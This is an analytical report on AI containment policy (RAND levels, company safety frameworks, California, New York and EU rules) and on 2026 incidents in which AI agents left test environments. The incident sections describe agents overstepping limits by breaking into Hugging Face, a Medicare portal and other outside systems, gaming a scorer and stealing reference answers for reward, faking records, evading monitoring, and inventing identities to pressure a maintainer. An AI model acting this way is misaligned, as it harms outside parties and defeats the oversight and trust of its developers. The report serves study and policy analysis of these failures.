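Many of the other measures would not help contain a model. Guards, visitor logs and checks on investors defend against people, and encryption protects the data on a stolen disk. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in a processor's memory during use, was one of the few steps that RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured. It hides the weights from whoever controls the machine, but it doesn't limit what the model can do with a browser.

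The insider-threat measures at SL3 most resemble containment. At that level, RAND advised developers to assume that an attacker has unexpected access, perhaps as an employee. An AI agent is in a similar position because it works inside the company with credentials the company gave it. Limits on an insider's access would also apply to an agent, but security training and programmes for reporting suspicious colleagues would not.

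### Google's framework and the Seoul commitments

Google adopted RAND's scale almost directly. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published the first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. The framework set out five levels of security for weights, numbered 0 to 4, and matched the upper four roughly to RAND's SL3 through SL5. At the highest level, hardly any people could access the weights. Google DeepMind (2024) said that its safeguards would focus on preventing the exfiltration of models and the misuse of their capabilities.

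The first version of Google's framework set its autonomy threshold at a model that could acquire resources and use them "to run and sustain additional copies of itself" on rented hardware. It classed this capability as a misuse risk. It left "misaligned AI", meaning systems that act against humans, as a possible topic for later versions, and noted that this might require new tests and controls. It also didn't specify which capabilities called for which security level. Google DeepMind (2025) added those recommendations the following February, and version 3.1, of April 2026, covers misalignment risk, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

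By then these company policies had become an international expectation. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies, including firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They repeated the White House wording on model weights and promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each company's framework would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

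This commitment was stronger than the White House text because it could have stopped a training run. But each company set its own thresholds, and nobody had the power to enforce them. Ministers at the same summit mentioned models that evade human oversight or replicate without permission as possible criteria for judging severe risks, but they did not require anyone to build barriers against either.

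### California's SB 1047

California came close to making some of this compulsory with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training began, developers would have had to protect the model against unauthorised access and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to promptly shut down training and every copy of the model under their control. They would also have had to write a safety protocol, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

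For weight security, the bill therefore set a trigger, an approximate level of protection, outside checks and penalties. It was weaker on containment. It counted the escape of model weights, or a model acting without a user's request, as a safety incident if either increased the risk of catastrophic harm. But it did not explicitly require developers to restrict what a model could reach during training. A shutdown switch works only after somebody notices a problem, which may be too late.

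Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, considered the requirements modest precautions for a technology that could cause catastrophic harm. Wiener argued that the largest companies had already voluntarily promised to do most of what the bill required. OpenAI replied that such rules should come from the federal government, and that a state law could slow innovation and drive companies out of California. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, feared liability for what strangers did with their models and asked how they could shut down copies they didn't control. Amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. After further changes, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

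The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection has some force, since the cost of training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The setting would be a poor basis for containment rules, because a model may already have tools and a network connection during training, before customers use it in any setting. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which did not require developers to build a shutdown capability.

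## Company frameworks and the first frontier AI laws, 2025 and 2026

The laws that followed the veto of SB 1047 rely heavily on documents the developers write themselves. GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union. The ability of those rules to address containment therefore depends partly on what the companies had promised.

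### Twelve frameworks, graded

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one. Six other companies had made the promise and not kept it. The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on each criterion from 0%, where the framework does not mention the subject, to 100%. A company that wrote "we may consider" a measure got a lower score than one that wrote "we will". Two researchers divided the criteria between them for scoring, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

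Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a lot without inventing anything.

Stelling and colleagues include a criterion for "containment measures", by which they mean information security that prevents a model from being stolen or copying itself out. This is weight security, and it covers escape only when the weights leave. A separate criterion, "assurance processes", covers evidence that a model won't cause harm through its own actions. Neither criterion directly measures whether a developer restricts what an agent can reach during training.

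| Company | Containment measures | Assurance processes | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% | 10% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 49% | 5% | 18% |
| Anthropic | 40% | 14% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 40% | 30% | 33% |
| G42 | 34% | 2% | 24% |
| NVIDIA | 30% | 7% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 22% | 20% |
| Cohere | 19% | 0% | 8% |
| Meta | 10% | 8% | 21% |
| Magic | 6% | 5% | 11% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 10% |
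| xAI | 0% | 0% | 16% |

The containment score gives 60% weight to how precisely the company describes its measures and 40% to its proof that they are good enough. Amazon received 90% for precision and 50% for proof, for a total of 74%. Its framework spends nearly three pages on security, names the encryption standards it uses, and describes mathematical checks on some of its measures. One would expect this from a company that sells cloud computing, and the measures mainly protect against theft.

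By contrast, xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", and the South Korean company Naver described no measures. Meta promised to give only a few experts access to its most dangerous models and to protect those models from theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". That wording would let Meta leave out any protection that cost too much.

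Anthropic and OpenAI instead lost marks because they described their defences for less dangerous models in some detail but were vaguer about defences for more dangerous ones. OpenAI also scored only 10% for specifying what its security must achieve at each capability threshold. No company scored more than 25% for having outsiders verify that its measures were sufficient.

The assurance scores, which matter more for agents acting on their own, were worse, with a median of 6%. The companies mostly described research they intended to do. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" for models at its highest level of misalignment risk. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this may be honest, since nobody has a proven method. But descriptions of planned research gave outsiders no way to judge whether a company was ready.

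The assessment also covered what a company would do when something went wrong. NVIDIA scored 75% for its incident procedures because it committed to regular safety drills. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 0%. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI had the strongest promises to stop development if safeguards fell short, but these earned only 50%. xAI said it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

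These scores are good evidence of what the public could hold a company to in 2025, but much weaker evidence of how well the company protected anything. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a company with excellent security and a short document would score badly. A company can also do less than its framework suggests, as xAI did when it released its Grok 4 model without the safety document its framework had led people to expect. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, so G42's third place calls for some caution.

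Some companies also weakened their commitments from one version to the next. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards, but by August xAI had changed the wording to say that it "may" arrange such tests. Google DeepMind removed the names of the internal councils responsible for safety decisions and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". Neither company gave a clear justification.

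### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic did explain its changes, which were larger. The first version of its policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next safety level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that unconditional commitment.

An earlier change affected the part of Anthropic's policy closest to containment. The 2023 policy required ASL-3 protections for a model that could survive and replicate outside the laboratory. In October 2024 the company made this threshold a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation but does not itself require stronger protections. Anthropic had concluded that the abilities in its original tests weren't dangerous enough to justify ASL-3. That may well have been right about replication, but the change left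 the policy with no automatic safeguard tied to a model's ability to operate on its own outside the laboratory.

The 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from the more demanding measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt. For models that could help experts create new biological weapons, or automate the work of large research teams, the industry-wide list recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the level meant to stop the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups. Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level unilaterally.

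Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one company paused while the others did not, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It had also found its earlier lists of required controls too rigid, and now prefers that a developer make a strong argument that its system is safe.

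Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Its working test for whether a model is highly capable is whether it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
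- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

Both conditions depend on information about rivals that Anthropic admits it will often lack. Neither promise applies if the leading companies are closely matched and at least one of them is careless, which is the situation that would worry people most.

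Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover released models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks, including those doing large-scale research unsupervised. An outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. A separate yearly review checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

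Some of the new text is closer to containment than anything in the 2023 version. It treats AI systems as possible insiders that could sabotage the company's work. Anthropic plans to log all critical development activity and have AI search the logs for "concerning behavior" by staff or models. It recommends three other measures for the industry but does not include them in its own plan: dividing up internal systems so that no model can reach too much, restricting what models may do, and reviewing the code they write.

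Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He regards flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle, so he paid less attention than usual to its exact wording. Stelling and colleagues argue that when companies' promises depend on what their competitors do, one company's lower standard lowers the standard for everyone. Anthropic's previous version already had a clause like this, as did the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining itself publicly, which the other companies had not done.

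Anthropic's argument is fairly strong against stopping altogether but weaker against unconditional containment. If a company seals off its training environment, its agents can't attack outsiders from there, whether or not its rivals do the same. This makes development somewhat slower and less convenient, but sets the company back much less than a pause would. A developer could therefore keep a competitor clause for pausing and still make a firm promise about what its agents can reach.

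Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board of directors, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, as that summer's incidents were beginning.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act was the first of these laws to place duties on frontier developers. It sets extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the machines they run on. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025.

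"Adequate" is vague, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to write more detailed guidance. It published the resulting *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's chapter on safety and security as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The Code is voluntary, and developers can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following it or by other means. Most of the large American developers signed, but Meta refused.

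The security part begins with Commitment 6, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reproduces. Signatories must protect their models against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft "along the entire lifecycle", so the duty applies before public release as well as after. Under Measure 6.1, the developer defines a security goal by naming the attackers it intends to stop. Measure 6.2 requires suitable protections, including those in the Code's fourth appendix.

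Measure 6.1 does not set a RAND security level. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses RAND's scale in its sample *Safety Security Framework*, which sets SL3 as the minimum. A company could adopt that minimum, but the measure lets each company choose which attackers to defend against, so anyone checking its work would first have to decide whether that choice was reasonable.

The appendix is more specific about models that act against their developer, which it covers under insider threats, alongside background checks on employees. It lists sandboxes around the model, such as virtual machines and isolation for the code it runs, to reduce the risk that the model copies itself out. It also lists checks on training data for signs of tampering, to reduce the risk of sabotage. Developers may use other methods that achieve the same objectives.

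This is the closest that any of the laws or their official guidance comes to requiring containment, but it is narrow. The sandbox's stated purpose is to keep the model's weights from getting out. It might also stop an agent from breaking into another company's computers, but only if the developer has restricted the agent's outside connections. The Act's general duty to reduce systemic risk could cover such break-ins, since a serious cyberattack by a model would be a systemic risk, but the Commission would have to argue that without a precise rule to cite.

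The Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market. Once a model is on that market, the Code's security duties also cover its development. But a model that a company uses only internally, outside Europe, may not be covered.

The Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

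### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

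California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including two relevant to containment. One is cybersecurity to prevent anyone, inside or outside the company, from transferring or altering unreleased weights without permission. The other is catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around "oversight mechanisms". The law itself does not require developers to use a sandbox, restrict internet access or reach any particular level of protection.

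Because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones, which gives companies an incentive to be vague. Stelling and colleagues add that the law leaves unclear what would count as a violation. It would be hard to prove, for example, that xAI had failed to maintain "appropriate" standards.

Companies can also keep their legally binding commitments separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and said in its February policy that it would address legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate documents. The rewrite of the better-known policy therefore does not necessarily change what California can enforce.

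Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The definition is narrower than the term suggests. For example, it might not cover a hypothetical case in which an agent leaves its sandbox during RL training, breaks into another company's servers and causes $10 million in damage, but nobody is hurt.

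- Theft or copying of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. In this case the weights haven't moved.
- Loss of control of a model also counts only if it causes death or injury.
- Harm from a "catastrophic risk" counts, but the law defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- Deception counts if the model used it against the developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that simply used an open connection has not deceived anyone.

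The developer could reasonably argue that it had nothing to report, because of changes made during the bill's passage. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The lower figure is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could have to pay it, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

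SB 53 also provides limited ways to check on developers. By default, large developers have to send risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services only every three months. The law protects employees responsible for safety if they report serious dangers or violations. Incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the office's first anonymised report is not due until 2027. The secrecy is defensible because the documents could help an attacker, but it means outsiders can't yet tell how well the reporting works.

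Two provisions of the California law could become more useful later. A framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a standards body produced a containment standard, the largest developers would have to explain publicly what they had done about it. The state may also accept a federal guidance document on incident reporting as a substitute for its own reporting rules if the document is at least as strict. A developer that chose to comply through the guidance and then ignored it would break California law, even if the guidance was voluntary everywhere else.

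In their 2025 versions, two other California bills dealt with who would check AI systems. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify the systems, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Approved and registered auditors would help with one weakness of SB 53, but neither bill set out what an auditor should require of a sandbox.

### New York and Illinois

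New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The reporting deadline is shorter than SB 53's, which would matter in a real escape because other companies may need to check their systems quickly. But the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply during the incidents of 2026.

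Illinois's SB 315 adds the outside audits that California left out, but their usefulness will depend on what the company's own plan includes. An auditor could quickly test Amazon's claim that it uses a particular encryption standard, but would have no security measures to test in a framework like Naver's, which listed none.

### How the instruments compare

The table applies the four tests of a containment standard to each instrument. It covers only containment, so a law can do poorly here and still be useful for other purposes.

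| Instrument | Trigger | Level of protection | Outside checks | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Partly: capability thresholds, but delays depend on competitors | Partly: SL4 for some models, as a recommendation to the industry | Partly: outside review of some Risk Reports | No: Anthropic decides |
| EU AI Act with its Code | Yes: models with systemic risk, throughout their life | Partly: sandboxes against self-copying, but the developer chooses the attackers | Yes: Commission can demand information and access | Yes: fines and recalls |
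| California SB 53 | Partly: internal use, with "extensively" undefined | No | Partly: summaries sent to a state office | Partly: up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Partly: same undefined term | No | Partly: state office, from 2027 | Partly: up to $3 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | No trigger specific to containment | No: company's own plan | Yes, from 2028, but only against that plan | None specific to containment |

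Of the instruments covered here, the EU's Act and Code together come closest to a binding containment duty, because only they combine a named technical measure, the sandbox, with a regulator that can inspect a model and impose a large fine. Only the Act is binding, so a developer can reject the Code and try to show that it meets the Act's general duties without using the sandboxes the Code lists. The Commission would have to judge such alternatives case by case.

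The Commission's enforcement powers began after the first of the summer's incidents, and by December 2026 it had held them for only about four months. California's law was in force throughout, but it did not require most escapes without casualties to be reported.

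## The cases of 2026 in which AI agents left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Anthropic then searched its records and eventually found four cases, the earliest from January. Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, caught agents targeting outsiders during one of its tests. In September, the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

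The last column of the table counts from the first known intrusion.

| Date (2026) | Whose model | Setting | What the agents reached | Cause | Who found it | Days before notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic | Cybersecurity test | A third party's system | Environment connected to the internet by mistake | Anthropic, in August | At least 182 |
| From April | Anthropic (three cases) | Cybersecurity tests | Systems of three organisations | Environment connected to the internet by mistake | Anthropic, on 24 July | At least 88 for the earliest |
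| 18 June | OpenAI | Internal research test | Public and non-public files on the Medicare portal | Agent with internet access got past the portal's blocks | OpenAI, by 12 August | 84 |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI | Cybersecurity test | Hugging Face's servers, passwords and private code | Agents overcame OpenAI's barriers | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | 9 |
| 25–28 July | Anthropic and OpenAI, tested by AISI | Cybersecurity test | GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and some of its users | AISI allowed internet access and didn't forbid such actions | AISI, on 28 July | At most 10, for GitHub |

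Google and Meta also had cases. In May, Google's Gemini gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian regional news site bzh.life. The article calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's January case came earlier. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot.

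### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off the filters that customers' requests pass through, as testers often do. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but because agents often need to install software, OpenAI gave them an internal service that fetched software packages from outside. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in this service. Many of the agents also shared one set of credentials for it.

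The trouble had started two months earlier, in training. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach, and it tried and failed to break into the package service to get them. By 13 May agents were finding notes that others had left on the service, and by 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed around that time.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The service crashed on 4 July under the volume of agent activity, and OpenAI discovered the next day that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

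Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the worker machines behind Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

OpenAI's monitoring did not detect any of this. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 19 July, an alert about agents that had broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure finally led OpenAI to investigate. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the intrusion when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

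Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

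Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board soon joined it. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks, but Wijk and colleagues say they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained those answers.

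Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The counts of agents involved are fairly reliable, because the investigators had the contents of the main message board and matched a sample of messages to the agents that wrote them. The account of the agents' motives is less reliable, because Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. They acknowledge that GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, might have misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had faked, though all the fakes the investigators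 found were small tests.

OpenAI also decided what the investigators could look into. It could redact non-public information, and the agreed questions left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. METR has asked for more access in future cases, including the ability to run the models involved and search their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

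### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environments because a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In all four cases, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model attacks the machines of a fictional company to find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the environments, and the prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about it until July. Checking every connection before the tests would have helped reveal it.

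The models got into real systems through ordinary weaknesses such as poor passwords. What they did then varied:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, and carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further in.
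- **An internal research model** scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised the company was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into a third party's system in January after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic found the first three cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. The search missed a batch of transcripts, and the January case turned up only when staff were collecting material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including RL training. A first filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reported on 9 September that this search found the same four cases again and nothing else as severe. Finding the known cases again is some evidence that the method works, but it doesn't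 show how many cases the method misses.

The first three cases involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. The reviewed runs were those in which Claude might have got online, but many of them may never have had a working connection, so this rate doesn't show how likely Claude is to attack outsiders when it can. A more useful figure would be the share of attacks among runs that did have a working connection.

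### Agents with permission to be online

AISI's test comes closer to supplying that figure. AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times on seven models, with the internet deliberately switched on and the developers' filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

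In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

These runs are good evidence that some models will deceive and target real people to finish a task, without anyone telling them to. They are also evidence that the choice of model matters, since all seven worked under similar conditions. They do not show whether a model can break out of a sandbox, because AISI had opened the connection itself and no agent tried to attack AISI's own systems. The SandboxEscapeBench study of March 2026 had already set out to measure that separate ability.

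The runs also can't separate the effect of the open internet from that of the missing filters, because AISI had no comparison group with the filters on. Customers don't get the models in this configuration, so the 21% can't be assumed to hold in ordinary use. Some prompts contained mistakes that led agents to think they could succeed only by going beyond the task. AISI points out that these mistakes don't explain all of the misbehavior, because agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI also can't say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

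Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). A second independent testing firm reported further cases on the same day as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

The Medicare agent had internet access too, but nobody had asked it to attack anything. OpenAI had asked an internal model, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research public spending on medicine. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then turned to the Medicare portal. When the portal refused some requests, the agent found a way around the refusals. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

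The damage was small. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server, and OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. But an allowlist for this kind of research task would probably have included the portal, because the agent had a legitimate reason to visit it. To prevent the intrusion, OpenAI would also have had to control what the agent did on permitted sites.

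### Finding out and telling the victims

OpenAI sent its first message about the Medicare intrusion 84 days after it happened, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. It had documented the incident internally by 12 August, 55 days after the intrusion, during a review of old agent runs. It sent the message 29 days later, on 10 September, to an address meant for security tips from the public. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it spent those 29 days "validating and investigating the facts".

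The Australian government was also slow to react. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours, and that the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the message arrived.

Anthropic's earliest victims waited longer after the intrusion to be notified than Medicare did. But Anthropic sent its July notifications three days after identifying the cases, so nearly all of that delay came from its not having looked for them earlier. OpenAI, by contrast, chose to wait 29 days. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

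Victims can't be relied on to notice a breach themselves. Hugging Face did, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't written. The known cases are therefore mostly those that developers looked for and chose to report, and the true number is probably higher.

The published totals also use different units. TechRadar's total is roughly 30 cases across four developers, while OpenAI told the inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving misaligned agents. A single case can affect several organisations, and AISI treats its 19 actions as one incident. Until developers agree on a unit, a rising total could mean more escapes, more searching or a looser definition.

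### Dangerous models or poor engineering

People who have studied these cases disagree about whether the models or the engineering was mainly to blame. The answer affects what a developer should fix first.

These incidents can readily be blamed on poor engineering. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. OpenAI had warnings from May onwards, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. The set-up also greatly affects how models behave. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they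 ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get.

Anthropic at first took this view of its own cases. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real internet was part of the simulation. It withdrew that claim in September, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

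The internal model that stopped by itself looks less reassuring because it continued the attack in most of the repeated runs. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

According to OpenAI's training records, an agent in one training task broke into the place where the reference answer was stored, copied the answer and received a reward. Attempts to probe beyond the permitted environment became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had unintentionally been teaching its model to look for ways around barriers. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

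Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence. But Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The two statements are compatible. Neither Anthropic nor AISI found an agent pursuing a goal beyond its assigned task. The agents at OpenAI were trying to get a passing score, and they were dangerous because they would harm outsiders to get it.

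This evidence suggests that the agents were able to reach outsiders because of poor engineering, and that they then attacked because of how the models behaved. Better engineering would have prevented every case in the table, but OpenAI would have had to do more than repair known flaws, since the agents took only a day to find another. Researchers told Axios that stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

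Better training has not removed the problem either. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In the original exercise, Mythos 5 had stated that the environment was simulated when it was actually on the real internet.

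## How developers rebuilt containment after July 2026, and what it cost

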